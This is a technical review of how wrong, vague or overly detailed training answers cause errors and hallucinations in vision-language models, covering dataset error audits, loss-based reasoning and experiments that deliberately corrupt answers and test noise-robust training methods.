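In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026) tried to find what caused the errors in Multi-PixMo, a new dataset of 2.8 million examples. They built it by using Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open vision-language model, to rewrite three English datasets in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

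For captions, the model rewrote a transcript of someone describing the image aloud, and could use the image only to check or clarify the transcript. For open questions, it translated what people had asked and wrote new answers from the image. For charts, tables and diagrams, it wrote both the questions and the answers.

While developing the open-question set, the researchers found that about 40% of the counting answers were wrong. Annotators corrected all of these by hand before release. Two expert reviewers per language then judged samples of the data. The table shows the share of content they judged correct. Its second column excludes counting questions.

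| Language | Captions | Open questions | Charts and tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.2% | 82.4% | 93.1% |
| French | 79.2% | 77.2% | 93.7% |
| German | 92.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Italian | 96.4% | 87.6% | 95.6% |
| Spanish | 96.8% | 89.2% | 93.2% |

I would not conclude from this that the model describes pictures better in Italian than in English.

Different people reviewed each language, and the two French reviewers agreed on captions much less than the two Italian reviewers did. Many disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether an object was white or grey, so a strict pair could lower a language's score by several points.

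Baiamonte and colleagues sorted the errors by whether they came from the source data, the model's limits or the rewriting process. Many came from the source data, where speech recognition had garbled some of the spoken descriptions and some charts had cropped labels or tiny lettering. Most of the remaining errors were ones that vision-language models often make: confusing left and right, miscounting, misjudging colours in poor light, and stating plausible details that the image doesn't confirm, such as that a dish contains chicken.

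Some errors come partly from the source and partly from the rewriting process. The researchers had told the model to stay within the transcript, so it copied a garbled phrase into the caption when the image didn't make the meaning clear. Where the image was clear, the model could correct the transcript. One transcript had "Haussmann Supple" for the words on a worker's shirt, and the new French caption correctly has "HOSMER SUPPLY". Rewriting also made the English texts 30 to 40% shorter, mostly by dropping secondary details.

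### From one model to the next

Developers use answers written by one model to train others. The ShareGPT4V captioner, for example, was trained on captions written by GPT-4V. Newer datasets also reuse old answers, as FineVision does by including LLaVA-Instruct. Wiedmann and colleagues had models rate every turn in FineVision for formatting, relevance, dependence on the image, and the match between image and question. None of these ratings measures whether the answer is true, so the description that puts the car on the wrong side of the SUV could score well on all four.

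A new model can learn from an older model's answers without copying every mistake. Suppose that for pictures of eight pens, the older model answers "eight" 60% of the time, "seven" 20% and "nine" 20%, with no pattern to its errors. A new model that learns these proportions and gives the most likely answer will say "eight". But the new model can still learn a systematic error, such as answering "seven" whenever two pens overlap.

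A simple model shows what this could do over several generations. Let $e_t$ be the share of questions that generation $t$ gets wrong. Suppose the next generation inherits a share $s$ of those errors and gets a share $n$ of the other questions wrong on its own:

$$e_{t+1} = s\,e_t + n(1 - e_t).$$

The error rate then settles at $n/(1 - s + n)$. With $n$ at 5% and $s$ at 90%, a starting error rate of 10% rises to 13.5% after one generation and eventually to 33%. If $s$ is 50% instead, the error rate settles at about 9%. In practice, developers also change the image encoder, the language model and the data between generations, which can lower both $n$ and $s$.

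Yu and colleagues found that training MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model, on LLaVA-Instruct raised its benchmark score but also made it hallucinate more. A text-only model wrote the answers in LLaVA-Instruct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the model writing the answers and the model trained on them can both read images and share the same weaknesses.

Models from the same company seem to miss some of the same errors. The best evidence comes from Saito and colleagues, who asked models to score caption sentences for accuracy. They measured the probability that a model scores a random correct sentence above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o reached only 58.2% on its own captions. On captions from five other models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were within about two points of each other. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was 7.3 points better on GPT-4o's captions and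 7.0 points better on GPT-5's, while GPT-4o was 3.0 points better on Gemini 3 Pro's. These are small gaps between two models, and every model tested did badly on Gemini 3 Pro's captions.

If a model can't recognize an error in its own answer, having it check again won't help much, and the error enters the next training set as fact. Developers can avoid this by getting the answer from another source. Baiamonte and colleagues had people recount the objects. In visual mathematics, models that wrote training data in 2024 often got the answers wrong, so dataset builders started from small sets of problems with reliable solutions and had language models write variations. The original questions and answers in CoSyn-400k, the source of Multi-PixMo's charts, came from the code that drew each picture. The code gives the exact value of every bar in a chart, but if the drawing cuts off the labels, the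 target answer is correct but can't be read from the image.

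## What training does with a wrong or vague answer

Instruction tuning does not check whether the target answers are correct. It lowers the same loss on every example, so a wrong answer's effect on the model depends largely on the answers to similar examples.

### The model that fits the data best

Take a large group of training examples that look alike to the model, such as close-up pictures of red traffic lights with the question "Is the light red?" Let $q(a)$ be the share of the group with target answer $a$, and $p(a)$ the probability the model gives that answer. The average loss is

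$$-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) = -\sum_a q(a)\log q(a) + \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Training can't change the sum that contains only $q$, because $q$ depends only on the data. The last sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $p(a) = q(a)$ for every answer. The model with the lowest loss therefore reproduces the proportions of answers in the data, including the wrong answers.

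Suppose 30% of the targets for the red lights are "no". The best-fitting model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, and its average loss is 0.61. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 99% would be closer to the truth, but its average loss would be 1.39, because its loss on each wrong target would be 4.6. Training would lower its confidence toward 70%.

The model can still answer every question correctly if it outputs its most probable answer, as many developers have it do, because in this example that answer is always "yes". It replies "no" 30% of the time only if it draws its answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Once more than half of the targets are flipped, the most probable answer becomes "no", and a model that outputs it gets every one of these questions wrong.

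More options give the right answer more protection. With ten options and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a 50% error rate leaves the right answer at 50% and each wrong one at under 6%. Even at an 80% error rate, the right answer leads by 20% to about 9%. In general, let $\delta$ be the share of wrong targets and $c$ the share of those errors that fall on the most popular wrong answer. The right answer stays on top as long as

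$$1 - \delta > c\,\delta, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta < \frac{1}{1 + c}.$$

| Type of question | $c$ | Error rate at which the right answer loses its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 1 | 50% |
| Ten options, errors spread evenly | 1/9 | 90% |
| Ten options, half of the errors on one option | 1/2 | 67% |
| Ten options, all errors on one option | 1 | 50% |

These thresholds apply to each group of examples that the model can tell apart, so the average error rate over the dataset can hide a group that has passed its threshold. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 questions about the colour of red traffic lights, 100 of them about distant lights. If annotators label 80 of the distant lights green and make no other mistakes, only 8% of the labels are wrong, but a model that can recognize distant lights will learn to call them green. If the same 80 errors were scattered at random over all 1,000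 examples, "red" would remain the most common label in every group.

The thresholds also hold only when the model has many examples to learn from. If 30% of yes/no targets are flipped at random and the model has only five similar examples, there is a 16% chance that most of them are wrong. With 25 examples, the chance is about 2%. Real models can therefore lose accuracy well before the error rate reaches 50%, and researchers have measured this loss by deliberately corrupting answers.

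### Why isolated errors take longer to learn

A large model can also memorise individual examples instead of predicting the average of a group. If it learns that one photograph of a red light goes with "green", its loss on that photograph falls to nearly zero. Neural networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions like this one.

Suppose 100 photographs show red lights, but five of them are labelled "green" and the other 95 "red". The model has one parameter shared by all the photographs, which links the look of a red light to the word "red", and one extra parameter for each photograph. At first, it gives each answer a probability of 50%. Each example therefore pushes the shared parameter towards its own label with a strength of 0.5, for a net push of $95 \times 0.5 - 5 \times 0.5 = 45$ towards "red". Each photograph's own parameter receives only that photograph's push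 of 0.5, so the shared parameter moves 90 times as far in the first step. The model then answers "red" for all 100 photographs, including the five with wrong labels. It has to go over those five many more times to memorise their labels.

Short training, such as the single pass over instruction data that Liu and colleagues used for LLaVA-1.5, gives some protection against isolated errors but none against systematic ones. If most distant red lights have the label "green", those examples all update the parameters that respond to distant lights, and the model learns the mistake about as early as it learns an equally common true pattern. Copying has a similar effect. When several source datasets contain the same wrong example, a single pass through the merged collection repeats the error several times.

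### A false noun in a long description

The description of the imagined street scene, "Two people cross in front of a yellow taxi while a dog waits outside the bakery", has 16 words, and only "dog" names something that isn't there. But "dog" can account for much more than one sixteenth of the loss. If the model gives it a probability of 2%, it adds 3.9 to the loss. If the other 15 words add 0.5 each, or 7.5 together, "dog" accounts for about a third of the total.

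Training responds by making "dog" more likely at that point in similar descriptions. The protection that a right answer enjoys in a multiple-choice question is mostly missing here, because a description can continue truthfully in many ways. After "while a", the next word might be "bicycle", "cyclist" or "pedestrian". Suppose the true continuations share their probability equally among $m$ words, and a single false word has probability $\delta$. The false word comes out on top when

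$$\delta > \frac{1-\delta}{m}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta > \frac{1}{m+1}.$$

If the correct training answers are split evenly among nine true continuations, a single false one becomes the most likely output when it appears in just over 10% of examples. If only one of ten options is right and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine, the right answer can still be the most likely output at an error rate of almost 90%.

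A model can learn to predict the words after "dog" from the preceding text, without using the image. Accurate descriptions also encourage the model to rely on earlier text, because that text is always true and staying consistent with it always lowers the loss. Neither kind of description teaches the model to correct a false statement it has already made.

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how strong this habit is. For each of 4,973 questions about images, they had ChatGPT write a description that contradicted the right answer. They then put the false description into the conversation as if the model being tested had written it, and asked the question. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 answered 71.2% of the questions correctly on their own but only 15.0% after the false description. Of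 the answers it would otherwise have got right, 78% changed to match the description. GPT-4V's accuracy fell much less, from 60.5% to 52.0%. The experiment tested finished models, so it can't show how much of the habit came from false training answers and how much from ordinary ones.

### True details that the model cannot see

A true target answer can still teach a model to describe things that aren't in an image. Suppose an image encoder shrinks every photograph so much that a small wall clock becomes a smudge. In the training data, 30% of the kitchen descriptions mention a clock, and every one of those kitchens has one. The model can't tell these kitchens from the others, so the best-fitting model mentions a clock about 30% of the time in any kitchen. If 30% of new kitchens also have a clock, 70% of its mentions will be false. The model receives the image, but it guesses in the same way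 GPT-4 did when it wrote LLaVA-Instruct without the images.

A similar effect appears in text-only models. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), models' false answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the target answers of unfamiliar training examples. Training them to reply "I don't know" to such examples could therefore change how they later answered unfamiliar questions.

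For vision-language models, the idea goes back to a 2023 observation about LLaVA-1.5. Many researchers blamed hallucination on false details in LLaVA-Instruct. Liu and colleagues found that hallucination fell significantly when they raised the image size to 448 pixels a side, even though the false details were still in the training data. They concluded that a model may tolerate a few errors but learns to hallucinate if too many targets contain details finer than it can make out. They gave no figure for the fall, and the larger model's scores on the object test POPE rose by no more than half a point.

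*HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by training versions of LLaVA with three image sizes. Each version described 100 photographs, and GPT-4 compared the objects in the descriptions with a list of those present. At 112 pixels a side, 79% of the descriptions contained at least one false object. This fell to 74% at 224 pixels and 64% at 336 pixels, while the descriptions stayed at around 110 words. With 100 photographs, the difference between 79% and 74% could easily be chance, but the 15-point difference is less likely to be. However, sharper images also prevent misreadings when the model is in use, whatever its training taught it, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of training.

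A second experiment by Zhai and colleagues tests the explanation more directly. They ran an object detector on the training photographs to approximate what an image encoder can make out. In LLaVA's training descriptions, they then put square brackets around every object that COCO's labels listed but the detector had missed. After training on these descriptions, the smaller LLaVA bracketed some objects in its own descriptions of new photographs. About 64% of the bracketed objects were not in the photographs, compared with 17% of the others, so the model had learned to mark its guesses. But a detector can miss an object because it is hard to see or because COCO's label is wrong, so the brackets probably mark some false labels as well as unseen details.

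Zhai and colleagues also trained an extra layer with an adjustable setting that ranges from only the objects the detector had found to all objects. Setting it fully to detected objects cut the share of descriptions with a false object from 82% to 76% for the smaller model and from 64% to 43% for the larger one. The smaller model's result is the safer comparison because the larger model still used brackets, which required slightly different scoring.

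### Unseen details or simply longer text?

Detailed training answers are also long, and longer descriptions contain more errors. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) traces part of the problem to the marker that ends an answer. The ordinary loss lowers the probability of this marker at every position before the end of the target answer. If the target continues past the point where a model would otherwise stop, having described all it can see, training teaches the model to keep writing.

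They tested whether the model's readiness to stop really depends on the image. When they covered an image with noise, LLaVA-1.5 became more likely to stop, and when they hid part of the text it had already written, it became less likely to. They then changed the loss. At every position where the target continues, they left the end marker out of the calculation, so that the probability of a word $w$ became

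$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_{j \neq \text{end}} \exp(z_j)},$$

where $z_w$ is the model's raw score for the word. Continuing the description no longer made stopping less likely. They trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5 further on LLaVA-Instruct with this loss, leaving the target answers as they were. The share of its descriptions with a false object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, and their average length from 101 to 76 words. It still named 74.3% of the objects that were really there, down from 77.1%, so the 25 words it no longer wrote had contained little that was true and new.

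Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, instead removed the details that a particular model can't see. They started from DOCCI, a dataset of long, human-written image descriptions. A language model turned each description into about 13 questions, and the vision-language model answered each question ten times. If more than 20% of the answers to a question were wrong, another language model removed the detail it asked about or made it vaguer, for example by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles". This cut the average description from 122 words to about 81. The table shows what three small models wrote after training on the original or the adapted descriptions. People checked for errors against the images, using 20 per model.

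| Model | Words per description, original → adapted | Statements contradicted by the image, original → adapted |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 109 → 55 | 33.4% → 17.1% |
| TinyLLaVA | 100 → 53 | 51.8% → 34.5% |
| PaliGemma | 62 → 65 | 20.4% → 18.3% |

The errors fell sharply only in the two models whose descriptions became much shorter. LLaVA's descriptions also covered fewer of the facts in the reference descriptions, 31.8% instead of 48.1%.

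In a control experiment that supports the same conclusion, Yanuka and colleagues repeated the procedure for LLaVA but removed details at random. By an automatic measure, 47.2% of statements were contradicted with the original descriptions, 34.7% after random removal and 33.7% after removal of the details LLaVA couldn't see. Random removal leaves roughly the same proportion of unseen details in the text, so it should have helped much less if unseen details were the main problem. Most of the improvement seems to have come from shorter targets, which fits their finding that errors become more common toward the end of a description. Choosing which details to remove did help a little, because it also preserved slightly more true content.

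### Newer models

Training on detailed descriptions has the same side effect in models from 2025. *ReflectCAP* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained two of them on 9,647 of DOCCI's human-written descriptions and checked each statement in the descriptions the models then produced. The share of true statements fell from 68.3% to 57.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 64.1% to 58.2% for InternVL3.5-4B, and neither model covered much more of each image. People wrote the DOCCI descriptions while looking carefully at the images, so false statements in them are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

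Min and colleagues' method has the model write image descriptions with the help of notes on its usual mistakes and omissions. When these descriptions replaced the human ones for the same images, the share of true statements rose slightly, to 69.9% and 66.5%. The new descriptions contain mostly things the model can recognize, but they are also in its own style, which could explain part of the difference.

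Another of their results suggests that imitation alone can make a model less accurate. They did no training and only put three human descriptions into the prompt as examples. The share of true statements fell by 18 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 5 points for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and by less than 2 points for GPT-4.1-mini. A model imitating descriptions more detailed than it can accurately produce will make up details, and stronger models apparently make up fewer.

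An older model can also get worse when trained on a stronger model's descriptions. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on 2,500 to 10,000 descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA's POPE score dropped below its original 85.9, and dropped further as they added data, although the teacher scored 88.9. They didn't separate the effect of the teacher's mistakes from that of true details LLaVA couldn't see. In *Teach with Blinks* (2026), every baseline method for training a 4-billion-parameter model to perceive fine detail lowered its score on hallucination tests.

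Poor visual perception can't explain every invented object, however. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 photographs, then asked it about each false object it had mentioned, for example "Is there a clock in the image?" Removing the objects for which it answered "no" cut the share of descriptions with a false object from 49% to 36%. In those cases, the model could apparently detect that the object was missing but had included it anyway. But they asked only about false objects, so a model biased toward answering "no" would also have done well.

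### The case for blaming false answers

*Prescribing the Right Remedy* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2024) sets out the more common view that hallucination comes from errors in the training answers and a shortage of questions whose answer is "no". The shortage clearly matters. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, the smaller LLaVA answered "yes" to between 73% and 87% of POPE's questions, although about half of the correct answers are "no". If 90% of the yes/no questions in the training data have the answer "yes", then "yes" is the best guess whenever the model can't tell, even if every training answer is correct. Hu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 on questions about the objects it tended to invent, including ones with the answer "no". Its average accuracy on POPE rose from 52.8%, little better than guessing, to 75.8%. But these results are evidence about the choice of questions and provide little evidence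 about the effect of wrong training answers.

Hu and colleagues also found that different models hallucinate different objects. For 2,000 COCO photographs, MiniGPT-4 most often added clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl added people and cars. The two models shared fewer than half of their 20 most common hallucinated objects. They were trained on different instruction data, so false answers in that data could have caused the difference, but their image encoders also differed.

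The two sides even disagree about what is in LLaVA-Instruct. Yu and colleagues found a hallucinated detail in about a third of its sentences. Zhai and colleagues maintain that GPT-4 added no false objects, and that the problem lies in real COCO objects that even people struggle to see. Part of the disagreement comes from what they counted, since Zhai and colleagues checked only whether objects exist, so a wrong colour or position wouldn't count. Still, theirs is a strong claim, because GPT-4 couldn't see the images it was writing about.

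In long descriptions by small models, unseen details and excessive length probably cause more errors than false answers do. The strongest evidence is the DOCCI results, in which training on accurate human targets made both of the newer models less accurate. None of these studies kept length and level of detail fixed and changed only whether the details were true, which would be a more decisive test. For short answers, such as the colour of a traffic light, length is not a factor, and a false target reduces accuracy directly.

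Some answers mention an object, such as a clock, that is in the picture but that the image encoder misses. A better encoder can make these examples useful for training, because it detects the object the word refers to. No encoder can fix an answer that mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, so false answers should account for a growing share of the harm as encoders improve.

### Terse answers and clashing formats

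Vague answers do the most damage when the model is unsure of the precise answer. Suppose a model can't tell distant bicycles from distant scooters. For the question "What is leaning against the wall?", 35% of the targets are "bicycle", 25% are "scooter" and 40% are "object". The model's most probable answer is "object", although most of the targets are precise. Without the vague targets, "bicycle" would be the most probable answer, at 58%. In close-up pictures, where the model can recognize a bicycle, "bicycle" would have 60% and "object" the same 40%.

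A model trained on short answers learns to be brief, even if the answers aren't vague. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo*, note that a model picks up this style even if developers freeze its language model and train only the connector. To get fuller answers, they took well-written responses, stripped or garbled them to resemble ordinary dataset annotations, and trained a model called Polite Flamingo to restore the originals. They then used it to rewrite the answers in 37 datasets and kept 970,000 examples after filtering.

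A reward model, which predicts how well people would like a response, gave the original annotations an average score of −2.42 and the rewritten ones −0.50. A model that Chen and colleagues trained on the original annotations was slightly more accurate than one trained on the rewritten ones, but its responses scored much worse. The terse answers evidently taught the model the facts well enough but made its style worse. When rewriting annotations, Polite Flamingo sometimes changed a correct answer or added something that wasn't in the image, and the filters may have missed some of these cases.

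Mixing short and long answers creates a further problem. One dataset may answer "What colour is the taxi?" with "Yellow", and another with "The taxi in the picture is yellow." Write $x$ for the image and question together and $d$ for the dataset an example came from. The best-fitting model then gives an answer $a$ the probability

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_d p(d \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, d).$$

In effect, the model matches a question to one of its training datasets and answers in that dataset's style. Anything that differs between datasets can serve as a clue, including the question's punctuation or the kind of photograph. If most examples of one type have one-word answers, a user who asks a similar question will probably get a one-word answer too. This is consistent with InstructBLIP answering "yes" to a request for a detailed explanation.

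Developers can add a clearer clue to the instruction, but accounts differ on how well this works. Chen and colleagues report that some of InstructBLIP's training instructions did ask for short answers, but the model didn't learn to follow the request because nearly all its training answers were short. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to ambiguous instructions and to training only InstructBLIP's connector while its language model stayed frozen. In their own model, trained with the language model unfrozen, the request for a single word or phrase helped on MME but lowered the score on the open-ended test MM-Vet from 27.7 to 26.3, so the clue didn't remove the conflict entirely.

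After training, LLaVA-1.5 could also follow a format request that its training data didn't contain. VizWiz includes questions that can't be answered from the photograph, for which the expected reply is "Unanswerable". When Liu and colleagues told the model to give this reply if the information was insufficient, its accuracy on these questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%.

A format request can't resolve a conflict over facts. If half the targets for a picture give the number of people crossing the street as two and half give it as three, the best-fitting model assigns each answer 50%, and its average loss can't fall below 0.69. It can do better only by learning a feature that distinguishes the two sets of examples. Suppose one dataset counts people who are half hidden behind a car and asks about "pedestrians", while another leaves them out and asks about "people". The model can learn both conventions,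 and its count will then depend on which word the user chooses.

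## How much accuracy falls when answers are corrupted on purpose

Researchers can measure the harm from false answers by replacing some of a dataset's target answers with wrong ones and training the same model on both versions. The images and questions stay the same, so the main difference is whether the answers are true. But the researchers choose the kinds of errors and where to put them, and real annotators and AI writers may make different mistakes.

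### Sixty thousand wrong answers

Gou, Yang and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind on vision-language models in *Corrupted but Not Broken*. They sampled 100,000 examples from the 665,000 in LLaVA-1.5's training mixture and had GPT-4o falsify a chosen share of them, called the corruption ratio. GPT-4o received each image with its questions and correct answers. In its false answers, it changed the number of giraffes from three to two, the color of a tennis court from blue to green, and "No" to "Yes". In a conversation about a lobster sandwich and clam chowder, it changed the meal to turkey and tomato soup and rewrote the list of typical ingredients to match. The researchers did not corrupt ShareGPT, the text-only part of the mixture.

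They followed LLaVA-1.5's training recipe, using either Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) or one of three sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion) as the language model. They then averaged 11 benchmark scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages for the Llama version.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 clean examples | 61.7 |
| 40,000 clean examples | 59.3 |
| 100,000 examples, 50% corrupted | 49.1 |
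| 100,000 examples, 60% corrupted | 39.1 |

Removing 60,000 examples from the training data lowered the model's score by only 2.4 points. Keeping them with wrong answers lowered it by another 20.2 points. Gou and colleagues found that corrupted examples did more harm than missing ones on most of the benchmarks, and the gap grew with the corruption ratio.

### Which tests suffer most

At 50% corruption, the scores of the Llama version fell very unevenly.

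| Benchmark | Type of answer | Clean | 50% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | Yes/no | 74.0 | 33.4 |
| POPE | Yes/no | 84.3 | 62.9 |
| MME, cognition | Yes/no | 42.9 | 31.7 |
| GQA | Short, often yes/no | 59.2 | 41.9 |
| OK-VQA | Short | 52.3 | 38.7 |
| TextVQA | Short, read from the image | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| MM-Vet | Open-ended | 34.7 | 23.5 |
| LLaVA-Wild | Open-ended | 66.3 | 57.3 |
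| SEED-Bench | Multiple choice | 66.9 | 63.3 |
| MMBench | Multiple choice | 66.9 | 63.8 |
| ScienceQA | Multiple choice | 75.5 | 74.0 |

The three yes/no scores account for just over half of the fall in the average, and the three multiple-choice scores for only 6%. MME gives extra credit when a model gets both questions about an image right, so random guessing would score about 37.5 on this scale. The corrupted model's perception score is slightly below that level.

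Much of this pattern could arise because yes/no and multiple-choice questions can take different amounts of corruption before the right answer stops being the most common one, but this is an inference that Gou and colleagues did not test. When GPT-4o flips half of the yes/no targets, right and wrong answers are equally common, and a model trained on them can do little better than guess. The multiple-choice examples in the training mixture come from A-OKVQA, which offers four options per question. If GPT-4o spread its wrong letters evenly, the right letter would remain the most common until 75% of the targets were wrong.

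The averages at 50% and 60% corruption support this explanation. The average fell 12.5 points as corruption rose from zero to 50%, then another 10 points as it rose to 60%. We would expect a steep fall just past 50% if yes/no targets go from evenly split between right and wrong to mostly wrong. But the yes/no scores probably don't account for the whole fall, because all three would have had to drop almost to zero to lower an average of 11 scores by 10 points on their own.

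The Qwen models scored even lower on POPE at 50% corruption, with 48.3, 32.1 and 26.3 from the smallest model to the largest. When correct and wrong training answers are nearly equal in number, a slight majority of wrong ones can lead a model to answer a whole group of questions wrongly. ShareGPT may have caused such a majority. It makes up about 6% of the LLaVA-1.5 mixture and contains no corrupted answers, so if the 50% refers to all the examples, about 53% of the answers about images were wrong.

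LLaVA-1.5's developers report POPE as an F1 score, which depends on how well a model identifies the objects that are present, so a score of 26.3 doesn't necessarily mean that the model got three quarters of the questions wrong. A model that answers "no" too often gets a low F1 score even if many of its "no" answers are right. POPE also has some wrong labels, but the models trained on clean and corrupted data were scored against the same labels.

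The model lost a quarter of its score on OK-VQA, which is harder to explain. The questions call for short answers with many possible errors, so any one error should be less likely to replace the right answer. GPT-4o may have picked the same plausible error for many similar questions, or the model may have learned to generally give plausible wrong answers when asked for a single word or phrase.

The multiple-choice scores may also have held up because ScienceQA consists of school science questions, many of which Llama can answer from what it learned before it was trained on images.

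### What the corrupted model can still do

Gou and colleagues also corrupted some types of data and left others clean. They grouped the datasets by the answer format the instruction requested: a single word or phrase, an option letter, or no specified format, as in conversations. When they kept the short-answer datasets clean and corrupted only the others, the model did about as well on short-answer tests as one trained on clean data, even though 60% of all its training answers were wrong. The same was true when they kept the multiple-choice or conversation data clean instead.

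These results suggest that the model could still recognize a giraffe. It may have learned to give wrong answers after certain format requests, much as a model trained on mixed datasets learns to give short answers to some kinds of questions and long answers to others.

The researchers then looked for the weights, the individual numbers in the model, that produce the wrong answers. They estimated the importance of a weight $W_{ij}$ as

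$$I_{ij} = \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|,$$

which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They ranked the corrupted model's weights on 1,000 corrupted examples and a clean model's weights on 1,000 clean ones. Then they took the weights near the top of the corrupted ranking, left out any that were also near the top of the clean ranking, and set the rest to zero.

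Disabling 0.84% of the weights this way raised the average from 39.1 to 51.4, and disabling 1.39% raised it to 57.1, recovering about 80% of the lost points. This is not a practical repair, because it requires a clean model, and anyone who has one can use it instead. The researchers widened their selection step by step until performance improved, so the result shows what is possible when someone can check the outcome. But it is good evidence that the model still had most of its abilities.

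Further training on clean examples is more practical. Even 20,000 clean examples improved the models at every corruption ratio tested, and with more, the models' average score quickly approached that of a model trained only on clean data. The developer still has to know which examples are clean.

### Asking the model about its own training data

Gou and colleagues used the corrupted model itself to find clean examples without outside help, a method they call self-validation. They gave it the image, the question and the target answer, followed by "Is the response correct? Answer yes or no". The clean set consists of the examples where the model assigned the lowest probability to the word "No".

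The test used 100,000 examples, half of them corrupted. Recall is the share of all clean examples that a method selects, and precision is the share of its selection that is clean. At 25% recall, precision was above 90% for every model trained on corrupted data except the smallest Qwen model, for which the method had little advantage. At that precision, a selection containing 12,500 clean examples includes fewer than 1,400 corrupted ones. Random selection would have a precision of 50%.

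They compared this with perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model finds the target answer itself and rises with the average loss per token. After training at 50% corruption, selecting the answers with the lowest perplexity gave a precision below 70% at the same recall, which would let in more than 5,000 wrong answers. This is expected because training on a wrong answer directly lowers its perplexity.

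Oddly, the corrupted models were better judges than a model trained on clean data. Gou and colleagues analyze this with Bayes' theorem. If a share $c$ of the answers is wrong, and the errors fall at random across images and questions, then

$$p(\text{correct} \mid V, Q, A) = 1 - c\,\frac{p(A \mid V, Q, \text{wrong})}{p(A \mid V, Q)}.$$

In a dataset where half the answers are corrupted, a question about the color of a red traffic light might be answered "green" or "red". If "green" makes up 8% of the wrong answers to such questions and 5% of all answers, the probability that "green" is correct is $1 - 0.5 \times 8/5$, or 20%. If "red" makes up 1% of the wrong answers and 40% of all answers, it is almost certainly correct.

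The researchers estimated the fraction's numerator by asking the model for an incorrect answer. After training at 10% corruption, the model gave GPT-4o's wrong answers a much higher probability when asked this way. Their probability under the ordinary question rose more slowly because the clean examples counteracted the corrupted ones. The fraction therefore grew, which made the wrong answers easier to spot. With more corruption, the probability under the ordinary question began to get closer to the other, and this advantage shrank.

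This describes the improvement but doesn't fully explain it, because the training data didn't mark any answers as wrong. The models might also have learned to recognize GPT-4o's writing style, since it wrote every wrong answer from the same prompt. Style can't help much in identifying a wrong answer that is only "yes" or "no", but it could help with longer answers.

The complete method is to train on the whole dataset, score the examples, and continue training on the ones that pass. At 50% corruption, it raised the Llama version's average from 49.1 to 60.2, compared with 61.7 for training on clean data. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the selected examples worked about as well as ones known to be clean. Continuing to train the model that was trained on corrupted data worked better than starting from scratch with the selected examples.

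### Robust losses and small-loss selection

Classification researchers had already developed several ways to train on noisy labels. Gou and colleagues tried some of them at 50% corruption and got these average scores.

| Method | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 45.8 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
| No defense | 36.0 | 43.7 | 45.6 | 49.1 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 38.8 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
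| Clipped cross-entropy | 37.6 | 44.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| MentorNet | 39.2 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| Co-Teaching | 39.8 | 47.7 | 47.2 | 48.0 |
| JoCoR | 39.3 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| Further training, low perplexity | 39.3 | 46.9 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Further training, self-validation | 42.3 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 60.2 |

Generalized and clipped cross-entropy are robust losses, which limit the influence of targets that the model finds very unlikely. If the model gives a target token the probability $p$, the ordinary loss is $-\log p$, while generalized cross-entropy uses

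$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

This multiplies the token's usual gradient by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, a token with a probability of 90% keeps 93% of its gradient, and one with a probability of 1% keeps 4%. Clipped cross-entropy matches the ordinary loss down to a chosen probability and is a straight line below it, so the slope stops getting steeper. Both losses also shrink the gradient from correct tokens to which the model gives a low probability, and those may be the ones it most needs to learn.

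MentorNet, Co-Teaching and JoCoR use small-loss selection, which trains on the examples with the lowest loss and drops the rest. In the version of MentorNet tested here, the model picks its own examples. Co-Teaching trains two models that pick examples for each other, and JoCoR also favors examples on which its two models agree. The reasoning is that a network learns common patterns before it memorizes exceptions, so mislabelled examples should have a high loss early on. At 50% corruption, wrong answers are too common to be exceptions, and GPT-4o had made them plausible to anyone who couldn't see the image.

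All three defenses made the Llama model perform worse than no defense, though they helped the Qwen models a little. MentorNet lowered Llama's MMBench score from 63.8 to 46.1, even though corruption alone had barely affected that score. Selecting examples by loss may have removed too many in formats that the model initially handled poorly, whether or not their answers were correct.

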